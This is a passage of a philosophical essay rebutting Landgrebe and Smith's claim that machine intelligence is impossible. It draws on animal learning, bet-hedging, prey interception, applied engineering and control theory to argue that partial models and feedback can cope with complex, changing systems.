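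Language narrows down the possibilities for anyone who can use it, so this narrowing can't by itself separate people from machines. It also weakens the argument from the number of possible conversations. Most of the 1,000 possible replies would be bizarre in any given context, and many of the others differ only in wording. If just five kinds of reply make sense at each turn, four turns allow $5^4=625$ kinds of conversation, not a million million. Five may be too few, but the calculation should count only the kinds of reply that make sense in the situation.

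Shared knowledge is a more plausible difference between people and machines. In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith argued that people acquire much of this knowledge by having a body and living a life. People learn the word "bitter" by tasting bitter things in the company of others who use the word. A machine that has never tasted anything hasn't learned the word this way, and it may miss things in a conversation about food. But people also talk competently about many things they have never experienced. A man can comfort a woman after a miscarriage, and someone blind from birth can tell a friend that her red dress will stand out at a funeral. These people rely partly on what others have told them. It is an open question how far that kind of knowledge can replace experience, and the fact that conversation is complex doesn't settle it.

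Landgrebe and Smith treat intentions as the most important difference between people and machines. They say in the 2019 paper that people don't need to predict their own next remark, because they decide what it will be. They say a machine has no intentions, so it can only compute a prediction of what its next remark should be, as a Go program predicts its own next move.

This is an odd description of a Go program. One could equally say that the program chooses its move, since it picks the one it rates most likely to lead to a win. Landgrebe and Smith answer that Go has a score a machine can calculate, whereas nobody wins a conversation, so a machine would have nothing to aim at. People have no general score for conversations either, but they adjust what they say according to whether the other person smiles, frowns or says "huh?". Landgrebe and Smith themselves stress how much people depend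 on this feedback. A machine can get a "huh?" too, though it is a much cruder guide than the score in Go, and it doesn't show a speaker what is worth saying in the first place.

Whether a machine must lack intentions depends on what an intention is. If it is a state that steers behaviour towards a goal and changes with circumstances, a simple booking system already has a primitive version, because it keeps prompting the user until it has a name, a date and a time. Human intentions are far richer and more flexible, but Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no machine could come close enough to them. If an intention has to be conscious, machines may well have none. But then someone has to explain why conversation requires consciousness, which Landgrebe and Smith don't try to do in the 2019 paper. They say they are interested there only in whether machines can interpret texts and hold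 conversations, not in whether machines can be conscious.

Rapaport asks whether people are supposed to have some "mysterious, vitalistic ability" that machines can't have. Landgrebe and Smith's 2019 paper suggests that they would say no. They write that a being wouldn't need human DNA or neurons to converse convincingly. Any entity with real intentions could evolve the ability, given enough time and pressure from its environment, if it could also change over generations much as human ancestors did. They argue that a computer couldn't be such an entity because engineers can only build what they can describe mathematically, and nobody has a mathematical model of human intentions.

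But this is the impossibility premise again, applied to the speaker's mind instead of to the conversation. It would show that machines can't have intentions only if engineers had to model human intentions to produce anything that does the same job, which is what A2 claims. So the unpredictability of conversation doesn't give Landgrebe and Smith a separate argument against machine intelligence. People find conversations unpredictable too, and the claim that they can cope anyway while machines can't depends on the argument about copying brains.

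## How do animals learn and act in a world that keeps changing?

In 2026, Landgrebe and Smith traced the machine's difficulty to learning itself, a problem that would affect far more than conversation. They argued that in a non-ergodic world, nothing guarantees that the regularities in past data will last. But animals also learn from the past in this same world.

### Learning without a guarantee

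Suppose a young thrush is finding out which berries are good to eat. Let $x_i$ be the look of the $i$-th berry it tries, and let $y_i$ be whether that berry turned out to be good. The thrush guesses from the look by some rule $f$, and the penalty $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. Statisticians use the name "empirical risk" for the thrush's average penalty over the $n$ berries it has tried:

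$$\hat{R}(f)=\frac{\ell(f(x_1),y_1)+\ell(f(x_2),y_2)+\dots+\ell(f(x_n),y_n)}{n}$$

A thrush that has misjudged 5 berries out of 100 has an empirical risk of 0.05. The true risk is the average penalty over all the berries it might meet, with each sort counted as often as it turns up:

$$R(f)=E_{(x,y)\sim D}[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of berries, meaning which sorts there are and how common each is. If the berries so far were a random sample from $D$, and the rule isn't so elaborate that it would have fitted any hundred berries, the empirical risk is probably close to the true risk.

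This reasoning fails if the thrush moves to a wood with different berries. Landgrebe and Smith call the training distribution $D_0$ and the later one $D_1$. They point out that when the two differ, a low empirical risk "provides no guarantee as to future performance". They hold that the two always differ for human intelligence, because people and their surroundings are non-ergodic.

The mathematics is right, but a difference between $D_0$ and $D_1$ doesn't by itself show that the thrush will do badly, because distributions can differ a little or a lot. Suppose that nine-tenths of the berries in the new wood are familiar kinds, in the same proportions as before, and the rest are unfamiliar. Even if the thrush misjudges every unfamiliar berry, its error rate is only $0.9\cdot 0.05+0.1=0.145$. One unfamiliar berry might still kill it, and it had no guarantee that the new wood would be so similar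 to the old one.

Non-ergodicity doesn't always involve such a difference, either. In the gamble that Landgrebe and Smith borrow from Peters, the gambler's wealth is non-ergodic, but the multiplier in every round is 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Someone who learned these odds from the first thousand rounds could rely on them in the next thousand. Landgrebe and Smith define non-ergodicity only with respect to a chosen quantity, so a learner can sometimes avoid the problem by tracking a different one, in this case the multiplier instead of the wealth.

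Animals have no guarantee either. Landgrebe and Smith's example of an ergodic system is an idealised bottle of water at rest, and they say the particles stop behaving ergodically if someone heats or shakes the bottle. By that standard every sunlit pond is non-ergodic, yet fish learn where to find food in ponds. If learning required a guarantee, fish could not do this and thrushes could not learn about berries.

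Animals sometimes fail because the world has changed. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which used to be a good way of finding the sea at night. On beaches with street lights behind them, many hatchlings crawl inland and die. This is a real distribution shift, and the formulas allow for failures like it. But they don't imply that every learner will fail whenever something changes, which would have to be true for an impossibility argument to work. Landgrebe and Smith ask at the end of their paper whether learning systems can acquire models that stay reliable as the distribution keeps shifting. They "remain confident" that the answer is no, but nothing in the formulas justifies this confidence.

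### Correcting errors

One way to deal with change is to keep correcting one's expectations. Psychologists often describe animal learning with a rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner made famous in 1972. In its simplest form, the animal expects a reward of size $V$, receives a reward of size $r$, and then replaces $V$ with

$$V+a(r-V)$$

where the learning rate $a$ is a number between 0 and 1. The animal moves its expectation part of the way towards what it has just received.

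Suppose a crow finds about 10 scraps of food a day in a car park, until a café opens next door and the number rises to 20. With $a=0.3$, the crow's expectation rises from 10 to 13, then to 15.1, 16.6, 17.6 and 18.3. Each visit removes 30% of the remaining error, so after five visits the error has fallen from 10 to $10\cdot 0.7^5\approx 1.7$. The rule doesn't represent the café, so the crow would adjust in the same way if the extra scraps came from a school trip or an overturned bin.

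A higher learning rate would correct the error faster, but it would also make the crow overreact to chance. If the number of scraps varies randomly around a steady average, the crow's expectation will vary too. In the long run, the spread of its expectation is $\sqrt{a/(2-a)}$ times the spread of the daily numbers, which is 0.42 times for $a=0.3$ and 0.90 times for $a=0.9$. A crow with the higher rate does hardly better than one that expects each day to be like the last. So a low rate is better unless the world changes often.

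Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, tested whether people adjust their learning rates to how often the world changes. They asked 18 people to choose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle, only one of which was correct each time. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, the favoured colour was correct 80% of the time and switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half of the participants started with the volatile phase. In both orders, people gave more weight to the latest result when the favoured colour kept switching.

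The researchers compared these people with a computer program that continually estimated how likely blue was to be correct, how fast that probability was changing, and how stable that rate of change was. The program didn't store a list of past results. Its average learning rates were within one standard error of the human ones, although nobody had tuned the program to match them. Behrens and colleagues report that it predicted 87% of people's choices, compared with 85% for the simple rule with a learning rate fitted to each person.

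The difference of two percentage points is small, but together with the change in learning rates it suggests that people not only apply the simple rule but also estimate how changeable their surroundings are. This estimate is a kind of model, but a very modest one. It wasn't an accurate model of the experiment, since the program assumed that the probabilities drifted gradually when they actually jumped. A version designed for jumps did no better at predicting what people chose.

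Other studies find similar adjustments. *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, a later experiment in humans, reports that average learning rates rose with volatility, from 0.39 with none to 0.55 with low volatility and 0.75 with high volatility. *Uncertainty in action-value estimation affects both action choice and learning rate* reports that rats' learning rates depend on how uncertain they are about the value of their options. Behrens and colleagues also cite work on macaques with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain. These monkeys based each choice only on the most recent result, as if their learning rate were fixed at 1.

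A defender can fairly object that two coloured rectangles aren't an open environment, since the experimenters' computer produced the changes and they were all of one kind. Error correction also fails in some environments. If the crow found 10 scraps and 20 scraps on alternate days, the rule with $a=0.3$ would leave it expecting about 14 before each good day and about 16 before each bad one. It would be wrong by nearly 6 every day, whereas if it stopped learning and always expected 15, it would be wrong by only 5. Error correction works only if things stay roughly the same for long enough that what the animal learns is still useful. Car parks and berry bushes usually do, even though nobody can prove that they will, and a program that uses the rule benefits from this as much as a crow does.

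### Hedging

Correcting errors doesn't help an animal if its first error kills it. It is safer not to depend too much on any one outcome, as Landgrebe and Smith's gamble can illustrate. A gambler who stakes everything in each round typically loses about 5% a round. If the gambler stakes only a quarter of their wealth, a win multiplies their total wealth by $0.75+0.25\cdot 1.5=1.125$ and a loss multiplies it by $0.75+0.25\cdot 0.6=0.9$. The typical growth factor is then $\sqrt{1.125\cdot 0.9}\approx 1.006$, a gain of about 0.6% a round. After 100 rounds with 50 wins, a gambler who began with £100 has about 52p if they staked everything each time and about £186 if they staked a quarter.

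The gambler still can't predict a single round, and the process is still non-ergodic. The gambler also doesn't have to get the fraction exactly right. A quarter is the best stake, but with these odds any stake below half leads to growth in the long run.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that the gamble, a series of coin tosses with known odds, doesn't generalise to real complex systems. But organisms do hedge in real environments. Many desert plants live for less than a year and depend on unpredictable rain. Some of their seeds germinate at the first opportunity, while others stay dormant in the soil for a year or more.

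Suppose that good and bad years are equally likely. A seed that germinates in a good year leaves four new seeds, one that germinates in a bad year leaves none, and dormant seeds survive. If all the seeds germinate at once, the expected number doubles each year, but the whole population dies in the first bad year. If only a third germinate each year, 900 seeds become $600+300\cdot 4=1800$ after a good year, then 1,200 after a bad one. Over the long run, the population grows by about 15% a year without any need to predict which years will be good.

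In 1966 the biologist Dan Cohen calculated what fraction of seeds should germinate in such conditions. Lawrence Venable studied annual plants in the Sonoran Desert for about two decades and reported in 2007 that species whose success varied more from year to year tended to keep more of their seeds dormant. This is what we would expect if dormancy is a hedge.

Natural selection presumably adjusted these fractions to past weather, so a defender could say that the plants will be in trouble if the climate changes, but that depends on how much it changes. In the example, a population that germinates a third of its seeds keeps growing in the long run as long as more than about 37% of years are good, so it could survive a substantial drop from the original 50%. Hedging makes an organism less dependent on the distribution it is used to, but doesn't make it safe under every distribution.

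### Catching a moving target

Animals also have to act before they can learn much about what is in front of them. A well-studied example is the outfielder problem of how a baseball player runs to the right place to catch a high ball. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* describes the traditional explanation, in which the player perceives the ball's initial direction, speed and angle, internally simulates its flight, and goes to where it will land.

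A player could manage with much less. Suppose the ball flies straight towards a stationary player at a horizontal speed of 10 metres per second and stays in the air for four seconds, with no air resistance and gravity rounded to 10 metres per second squared. The table gives the ball's height above the player's eyes divided by its horizontal distance from the player, which is the tangent of the angle at which the player looks up.

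| Time | Ball will land 10 m in front of the player | Ball will land at the player | Ball will land 5 m behind the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 seconds | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 3 seconds | 0.75 | 1.50 | 3.00 |

The number rises at a steady rate only if the player is in the right place. If the rise slows down, the player should run forwards, and if it speeds up, backwards. A player who keeps the rise steady will meet the ball without working out its speed, distance or landing point. Researchers call this strategy optical acceleration cancellation.

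Dennis Shaffer, Michael McBeath and their colleagues studied whether dogs use a related strategy, running so that the target seems to move in a straight line at a steady speed. They strapped small cameras to the heads of two dogs and threw Frisbees for them. McBeath told HealthDay, a health news service, that they recorded 30 catches in which the Frisbee stayed in view. *How Dogs Navigate to Catch Frisbees* reports that the dogs kept the Frisbee on a straight optical path. When it swerved sharply, they maintained the old optical path until they apparently no longer could, then began a new one. Two dogs are a small sample, but a swerving Frisbee is a good test because a dog that had worked out the landing point at the start would have gone to the wrong place.

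It is doubtful that people use the straight-line strategy. McLeod, Reed and Dienes (2001), in *Toward a Unified Fielder Theory*, found that departures from a straight optical path often did not predict which way people would run. McLeod and colleagues had more success with an extended version of optical acceleration cancellation, which also controls how fast the player turns to keep looking at the ball. A simulated fielder using it ran along paths they couldn't distinguish from real fielders' paths. Fink, Foo and Warren (2009), in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, compared both strategies with internal prediction, and their results also favoured acceleration cancellation over the straight-line strategy.

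Newer evidence suggests that people do predict, however. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, had people chase 900 virtual balls each, and analysed the results for 11 participants. In some trials, gravity was 10% stronger or weaker than on Earth. When the ball was going to land in front of them, people ran along more curved paths under stronger gravity, whereas the optical strategy implied less curved ones. A model that combined what people saw with an assumption about gravity fitted their paths better. The two accounts are almost impossible to tell apart under normal gravity, which may be why earlier experiments didn't reveal the difference. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, concluded that acceleration cancellation also doesn't explain how people judge whether they can reach a ball.

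These results help Landgrebe and Smith less than they might seem to, because Aguado and López-Moliner's model keeps updating its prediction as the player runs and uses only a few visual quantities, along with the ball's size and the strength of gravity. But baseball is also limited evidence against Landgrebe and Smith. A ball in flight is close to a logic system, like the missile they contrast with city traffic, so people could have an adequate model of it even if the impossibility premise is true. An insect trying to escape is a better test.

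Simple feedback seems to be enough for some hunters. In *Interception by two predatory fly species is explained by a proportional navigation feedback controller*, Fabian, Sumner and colleagues (2018) reconstructed the flights of robber flies and killer flies in three dimensions. In proportional navigation, the hunter turns at a rate proportional to how fast the direction to the target is changing. It responds to how the prey moves across its view and doesn't need to predict where the prey will go.

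Dragonflies appear to use a more sophisticated method, predicting how their prey will move. *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies*, a review, reports that dragonflies that hunt from a perch catch between 83% and 97% of the prey they pursue. Several steering rules could explain their flight paths, so Matteo Mischiati, Huai-Ti Lin, Anthony Leonardo and their colleagues also tracked the dragonfly's head and body. They concluded in 2014 that most of the steering relies on internal models, which predict how the dragonfly's own body will respond and how the prey will move. The dragonfly uses vision mainly to react when the prey does something unexpected. HHMI, the research institute where Leonardo led the work, compared these models with the ones that guide human movement. *A predictive focus of gain modulation encodes target trajectories in insect vision* (Wiederman, Fabian and colleagues,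 2017) reports that single neurons in dragonflies become more sensitive just ahead of a target's path.

So animals do use models, but the dragonfly's model of its prey is extremely limited. It helps the dragonfly anticipate where a fly will be a moment later, but nobody could use it to build or emulate a fly. Lin and Leonardo (2017), in *Heuristic Rules Underlying Dragonfly Prey Selection and Interception*, describe the steering as an attempt to keep three things constant: the prey stays directly overhead, the dragonfly's body points in the direction of the prey's flight, and its head stays turned towards the prey. When the prey upsets this arrangement, the dragonfly manoeuvres to restore it. *Fish couple forecasting with feedback control to chase and capture moving prey* likewise attributes successful hunting in fish to short-term forecasts combined with correction. In both cases, a partial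 model and frequent observation are enough to catch prey that is itself a complex system.

### Is any of this intelligence?

Landgrebe and Smith can reply that they never denied any of this, because they don't count learning or hunting by fixed strategies as intelligence. Under their definition, which comes from the German philosopher Max Scheler, an organism behaves intelligently when it responds in a meaningful and fitting way to a situation new to both it and its species. It must also do so suddenly, without trial and error, and independently of its earlier attempts.

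None of these organisms meets Scheler's standard, because the crow in the car park needs several visits, the seeds follow an inherited pattern, and dragonflies have hunted flying insects for millions of years. A defender could therefore accept that a machine might learn, hedge and intercept as well as they do, and still deny that it would be intelligent. The defender would then use the risk formulas for a different purpose, to show that past data can't ensure a fitting response to something new, and would add that an intelligent animal has some resource besides past data.

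This reply is consistent, but it leaves out most of what animals do to stay alive and most of how people cope. A new waiter learns by mixing up orders, copies the other waiters, and relies on habit once the work is familiar. An AGI only has to cope about as well as people do, and people cope largely in these unintelligent ways. A defender can say that the remaining cases matter most, and sometimes they do, since a waiter may face a kind of emergency that no one in the restaurant has seen before. But people often handle new emergencies badly, so an AGI wouldn't need to handle all of them well.

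Scheler's definition also fits poorly with the standard that Landgrebe and Smith took from Brooks in 2021, survival and reproduction in a changing environment. Insects meet that standard, mostly through inherited abilities that Scheler doesn't count as intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith can choose either standard, but they can't dismiss the dragonfly because it isn't intelligent in Scheler's sense and also claim that the complexity of the environment prevents machines from doing what insects do.

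It is also hard to tell when an animal has met Scheler's standard. In 2002 Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik described a captive New Caledonian crow called Betty who, in nine out of ten trials, bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. It looked like a sudden solution to a new problem. But in 2016 Christian Rutz and his colleagues reported that wild-caught crows of the same species also bend the plant stems they use as tools, so Betty may have been applying a behaviour her species already had to a material that was new to it.

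Betty may still have been clever to apply an old technique to an unfamiliar material. Probably all intelligent behaviour involves some reuse of this kind, because an animal that found nothing familiar in a situation could respond well only by luck. If so, what matters is how well an animal or a machine can use what it has learned in cases that are only partly like the old ones. Learners can be better or worse at this, and we can't tell how good a machine could become just from the fact that $D_1$ differs from $D_0$.

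Landgrebe and Smith distinguish a basic kind of intelligence, which people share with higher animals, from a kind unique to people and closely connected with language. Their claim that nobody will ever build a machine with the general cognitive performance of a crow must therefore concern the basic kind, as must their example of a foraging parrot that masters a new situation without trial and error.

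If the parrot really does this, then even intelligence in Scheler's demanding sense doesn't require an adequate model of one's surroundings, because by Landgrebe and Smith's own account the parrot has no mathematical model of the situation and can't have learned the answer from earlier cases. The modelling requirement would then fail in the kind of case where it seemed most plausible. Landgrebe and Smith can still say that nobody understands how the parrot does it, and that engineers can't build what they don't understand. But then the obstacle would be the lack of a model of the parrot's brain, and the unpredictability of the forest would be irrelevant.

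## How does applied science succeed with systems it cannot fully model?

Landgrebe and Smith hold that all organisms and all of inanimate nature are complex systems, whose behaviour mathematical models cannot capture. Yet planes fly through inanimate nature, and many medicines work on organisms. A critic can't explain this by saying that engineers and doctors manage without models, as a parrot does, because they use mathematics. So either the impossibility premise is false, or applied science can succeed without the kind of modelling it rules out.

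### A few hard-won models

Landgrebe and Smith's explanation, in their reply to the symposium, is that physicists derive simplified models from nature and engineers use these models to build logic systems. They add that such models were hard to find and cover only a tiny fraction of the complex systems around us. One of their examples is a nuclear reactor, which they count as a logic system until it gets out of control and becomes a complex one. Coolant and control rods keep the reactor in the narrow range of conditions where fairly simple equations describe it.

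In *Sam Harris and the Myth of Machine Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith accept that models can capture some of what complex systems do. They say that models can emulate consistently repeating patterns, such as the sleep-wake cycle, and that machine translation works because its inventors found a logic system close enough to some of the outputs of human language.

Simple models are also useful for infectious disease. If a person with measles would infect 15 others in a population with no immunity, an outbreak can't keep growing once more than 14 people in 15 are immune, because each patient then infects fewer than one other on average. This calculation leaves out nearly everything about the people concerned. Adding those details wouldn't necessarily help, since *Some Remarks about the Complexity of Epidemics Management* (2017) concludes that it is usually too hard to compute a response plan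 from a fully detailed model.

The explanation fits a lot of technology. Fjelland, who sympathises with Landgrebe and Smith, agrees in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* that mathematical models have had their greatest success in the design of machines. But the explanation is hard to reconcile with the official definition, on which any one of the seven properties makes a system complex. A refrigerator would count as complex because it is driven, which means that it runs on energy from outside. Landgrebe and Smith notice this and answer that a machine's drivenness doesn't matter for its main function, just as the heat from a computer doesn't matter to the person using it.

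That is a sensible answer, but it makes complexity depend on what someone wants from the system. The heat matters a great deal to an engineer who has to cool a hall full of computers. If we can ignore a refrigerator's drivenness because it doesn't affect the task, we should also ask which properties of any other complex system affect the task.

The explanation also leaves something out. A plane may be a logic system, but the air around it isn't.

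### Planes, medicines, forecasts and asteroids

In a passage that Rapaport quotes in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Landgrebe and Smith call turbulence one of the simplest complex systems and say that nobody can model it well enough to compute its flows. *Pluralistic Modeling of Complex Systems* (2010) also suggests that turbulence may be irreducibly complex. American and European rules for large aircraft specify a range of standard gusts, and designers calculate how heavily each would load the wings instead of trying to compute the turbulence that a plane will meet. The structure must withstand one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service. To design for this, they need to know roughly how strong gusts get, but they don't need to predict when the next one will arrive.

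If this rough knowledge is an adequate model of the air, then the premise that such a model is impossible is false for the task of keeping the wings on. If it isn't, then a machine can cope with turbulent air without an adequate model of it, and the premise that it needs one is false. Landgrebe and Smith can fairly say that surviving gusts is one narrow task and that an AGI would have to do a great many. But that objection concerns the range of tasks, and the complexity of the air doesn't support it.

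Medicine deals with organisms, which are harder to model than air. Fjelland repeats the book's point that nobody can model even a primitive single-celled organism, because more than 100,000 biomolecules interact in it. Doctors can still kill bacteria, which are single-celled organisms, with antibiotics. In 1948 Britain's Medical Research Council published a trial that had randomly assigned tuberculosis patients to bed rest with the antibiotic streptomycin or bed rest alone. After six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died, compared with 14 of the 52 others. Biologists worked out only later how the drug stops bacteria from making proteins properly.

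In many patients the bacteria evolved resistance, and after five years most of the treatment's early advantage had gone. Evolutionary character is the first of Landgrebe and Smith's seven properties, and here it made the treatment fail much as they would expect. But the researchers could see the failure, and when they added a second drug, resistance became much rarer.

Partial models of the body can also be dangerously wrong. Doctors knew that people with certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so they expected drugs that suppressed these heartbeats to save lives. In a trial of two such drugs, published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. Landgrebe and Smith are right that a model of a complex system can't be trusted just because it is plausible. The researchers found the mistake by comparing deaths in the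 two groups, without a better model of the heart. They did have to assume, with no guarantee, that later patients would resemble those in the trial.

Weather forecasters rely on a large mathematical model whose limits are well known. Suppose that errors in a forecast double every two days. Halving the error in the starting measurements then adds only two days of useful forecast, and halving it again adds only two more. Meteorologists commonly put the limit for day-by-day forecasts at about two weeks. Within that limit, forecasting centres run their models dozens of times from slightly different starting points to see how far the results spread, and they add new measurements several times a day.

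How accurate a forecast has to be depends on the decision. Simon says in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* that forecasters can rarely tell more than a few hours ahead exactly which houses a hurricane will hit. An official deciding whether to evacuate a whole county doesn't need to know that. *Pluralistic Modeling of Complex Systems* cites 16 reasons for making models besides prediction, including training practitioners and supporting decisions in a crisis. The list comes from Joshua Epstein, who builds computer models of societies.

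*Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) says that a machine can at best partially emulate the human mind, as a forecast partially emulates the weather. The comparison is less discouraging than Landgrebe and Smith intend, since people plan harvests and flights around forecasts. Knowing that an emulation of the mind is partial doesn't tell us whether it would be enough for AGI or fall far short.

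Simon also discusses two asteroid missions. NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft collected material from an asteroid 200 million miles away and sent it back to Earth. NASA's DART spacecraft hit an asteroid 160 metres wide at 14,000 miles per hour and changed its path. The equations for several bodies moving under gravity generally have no exact solution and can be chaotic, but good approximations were enough for both missions. Simon thinks such successes contradict the impossibility premise as literally stated, but not its underlying point, because nobody can promise that approximation will always work.

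Landgrebe and Smith would reply that the solar system is close to a logic system. That covers the orbits, but an asteroid can also be a loose heap of rubble. Nobody knew in advance how much debris the impact of NASA's DART spacecraft would throw up, and the debris added to the push. The engineers used an accurate model for the journey, and the spacecraft steered itself by camera for the last four hours. For the collision, NASA set a very modest minimum target of changing the asteroid's orbit around its larger companion by 73 seconds, and the actual change was about 33 minutes.

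### What stops a car?

In their reply to the symposium, Landgrebe and Smith say that engineers can make a device that meets given requirements only if they have a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. Elsewhere in the reply, they say that engineers need some way of testing machines, but not necessarily a mathematical one. Their example is friction. They say nobody has a mathematical model of how tyres slow down a car or a plane.

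Cars and planes must meet stopping requirements, and they use their tyres to stop. So if both statements are literally true, nobody can engineer a car to stop within a required distance.

The second statement is probably an exaggeration. A standard formula gives the braking distance of a car with speed $v$ as

$$\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ measures the grip between tyre and road. At 30 metres per second, the distance is about 57 metres on a dry road with $\mu=0.8$ and about 459 metres on ice with $\mu=0.1$. Engineers get $\mu$ by measuring it, since they can't calculate it from the physics of rubber and asphalt. For more detailed work they often use a formula developed by the Dutch engineer Hans Pacejka and his colleagues, which fits a curve to measured tyre forces. It is widely known as the "magic formula" because its shape doesn't come from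 physical theory.

Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean that nobody has derived tyre friction from basic physics, which is true. The implications depend on whether a fitted curve counts as a mathematical model. If it does, friction has a model, and engineers can get models good enough for their purposes by fitting curves to data from things they don't understand. If it doesn't, engineers can meet requirements without a model of everything the device depends on, provided they test it. (They also settle the design of neural networks by testing rather than derivation.) Either way, the rule that engineering needs a predictive model is weaker than it looked, and step B1 of the argument relies on the same idea.

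A defender could answer that friction is a small gap in an otherwise good model, and that tyres behave much the same from one test to the next, whereas a brain doesn't. That distinction is reasonable, but it makes the obstacle a lack of repeatability, which is a matter of degree and depends on which behaviour someone wants to reproduce. The engineer William Jacobs made a similar point to Rapaport about water moving in a glass. He said that engineers never have a perfect model of anything, so they ask how much accuracy the job requires and design for that.

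Drivers can't measure the coefficient of friction $\mu$ between tire and road before they brake, and it may change halfway through a bend. Anti-lock brakes work without identifying the surface. Sensors measure each wheel's speed, and when a wheel slows so sharply that it is about to lock, the system eases the brake and then reapplies it, several times a second.

### Steering without a forecast

Anti-lock brakes use feedback, meaning they measure what has happened and adjust what they do next. James Watt's governor for steam engines, introduced in 1788, is a much older example. Simon mentions it as a machine that Landgrebe and Smith would have to count as a logic system. When the engine speeds up, two spinning balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, and when it slows down, they drop and open the valve. This kept the speed of a mill's engine fairly steady when workers connected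 or disconnected machines, without anyone having to predict these changes. Engineers used governors for decades before James Clerk Maxwell published a mathematical analysis of them in 1868.

A boat with an autopilot shows how this works. Let $x(t)$ be how many metres the boat is to the right of its course at step $t$, let $u(t)$ be the autopilot's correction, and let $d$ be the push from the wind at each step. Then

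$$x(t+1)=x(t)+u(t)+d$$

The wind pushes the boat 1 metre to the right at every step, so $d=1$, but the autopilot cannot measure the wind. If it does nothing, the boat drifts without limit. If it corrects half of the current error at each step, so that $u(t)=-0.5x(t)$, the boat settles 2 metres off course, where the correction of 1 metre to the left cancels the wind's push.

The designer can remove this standing error by making the autopilot add up its past errors. Let $S(t)$ be the sum of all the errors before step $t$, and let

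$$u(t)=-0.5x(t)-0.1S(t)$$

The table shows the boat's distance from its course in metres, starting from zero.

| Step | Correcting the current error only | Also using the sum of past errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 2.00 | −0.03 |

As long as the boat is to the right of its course, the sum keeps growing and the correction gets stronger. The sum can stop changing only when the error is zero, so the boat can settle only on its course. $S$ ends up at 10, where the correction of $0.1\cdot 10=1$ exactly offsets the wind. If the wind became three times as strong, $S$ would settle at 30.

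The designer doesn't need an accurate model of the boat either. Suppose each correction moves the boat $b$ times as far as the designer intended. The boat still settles on its course for any $b$ between 0 and about 4.4. If $b$ is negative, perhaps because someone has wired the rudder backwards, every correction pushes the boat further off course. So the designer needs to know which way the rudder turns the boat and very roughly how strongly, but little else.

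Real wind comes in gusts. Suppose instead that the push at each step is random, averaging zero with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and independent of earlier pushes, so nobody can forecast it from them. Without steering, the standard deviation of the boat's position grows to 10 metres after 100 steps and keeps growing. With the simple correction $u(t)=-0.5x(t)$, the standard deviation never exceeds about 1.15 metres.

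The unsteered boat's position is non-ergodic by Landgrebe and Smith's own definition, because its average never settles to a fixed value, however long someone watches. The steered boat's position is ergodic, although the gusts are just as unpredictable. Engineers can sometimes make an irregular system regular enough by correcting it, as control rods do for a reactor, so they don't have to find a regular one in nature and model it.

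Feedback has limits. An autopilot can't correct for a gust that capsizes the boat, and corrections that come too late can make the boat's swings larger. The autopilot also needs an error it can measure, and in many tasks, such as conversation, there is no measure as precise as distance from a course.

### How much of a model does control need?

The autopilot contains no description of the wind or the sea, but some mathematical results seem to imply that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of that system. If they do, Landgrebe and Smith could use a theorem to defend the modelling requirement.

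The best-known result is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby (1970) published in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They consider a system whose states occur with fixed probabilities and a regulator that responds to each state, with the state and response together determining the outcome. They call a regulator good if it makes the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of their unpredictability, as low as possible. They prove that the simplest good regulator always gives the same response to a given state. They call this regulator a model of the system because it maps the system's states to responses.

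Conant and Ashby use "model" in a very weak sense. Suppose a heater keeps a house at a constant temperature by using setting 1 on mild days, 2 on cold days and 3 on freezing days. The list of three settings is a model of the weather in this sense, but nobody could use it to forecast tomorrow's weather. If the house were so well insulated that setting 1 was always right, a heater stuck on setting 1 would also contain a model in this sense.

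Entropy is also an odd measure of good regulation, because a heater that kept the house at exactly 5 degrees would score as well as one that kept it at exactly 20. And the theorem assumes that the regulator can respond to the state of the system itself, but the autopilot reacts only to errors after they happen. Control by error can't remove all variation, which is why Conant and Ashby regard it as inferior, but keeping a boat within a metre or two of its course is good enough for most purposes.

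In *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth, a researcher in the theory of agents, criticises the original theorem and proves a stronger one. In his version, the regulator receives data about the system and stores a summary before it learns which of many possible tasks it must perform. If the tasks are varied enough, the summary has to preserve all the information in the data about the probabilities of the system states that matter for the tasks. The summary is then a model in a much more ordinary sense than the original theorem's. It can still be incomplete, because the regulator needs only what the data support and the tasks require.

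Engineers use a more specific result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham set out in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (1976). It applies when fixed linear equations describe both the system and a disturbance that doesn't die away, and the controller must bring the error to zero even if the system's parameters change slightly. Francis and Wonham prove that such a controller must use feedback from the error and contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance.

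In the boat example, the steady wind follows the rule $d(t+1)=d(t)$. The sum of past errors is the required copy because it follows the same rule once the boat is on course and the sum stops changing. If the wind strengthened by 0.1 at every step, a single sum would leave the boat 1 metre off course, and the designer would need a second sum that accumulates the first. For waves that push the boat back and forth regularly, the autopilot would need a component that oscillates at the same frequency.

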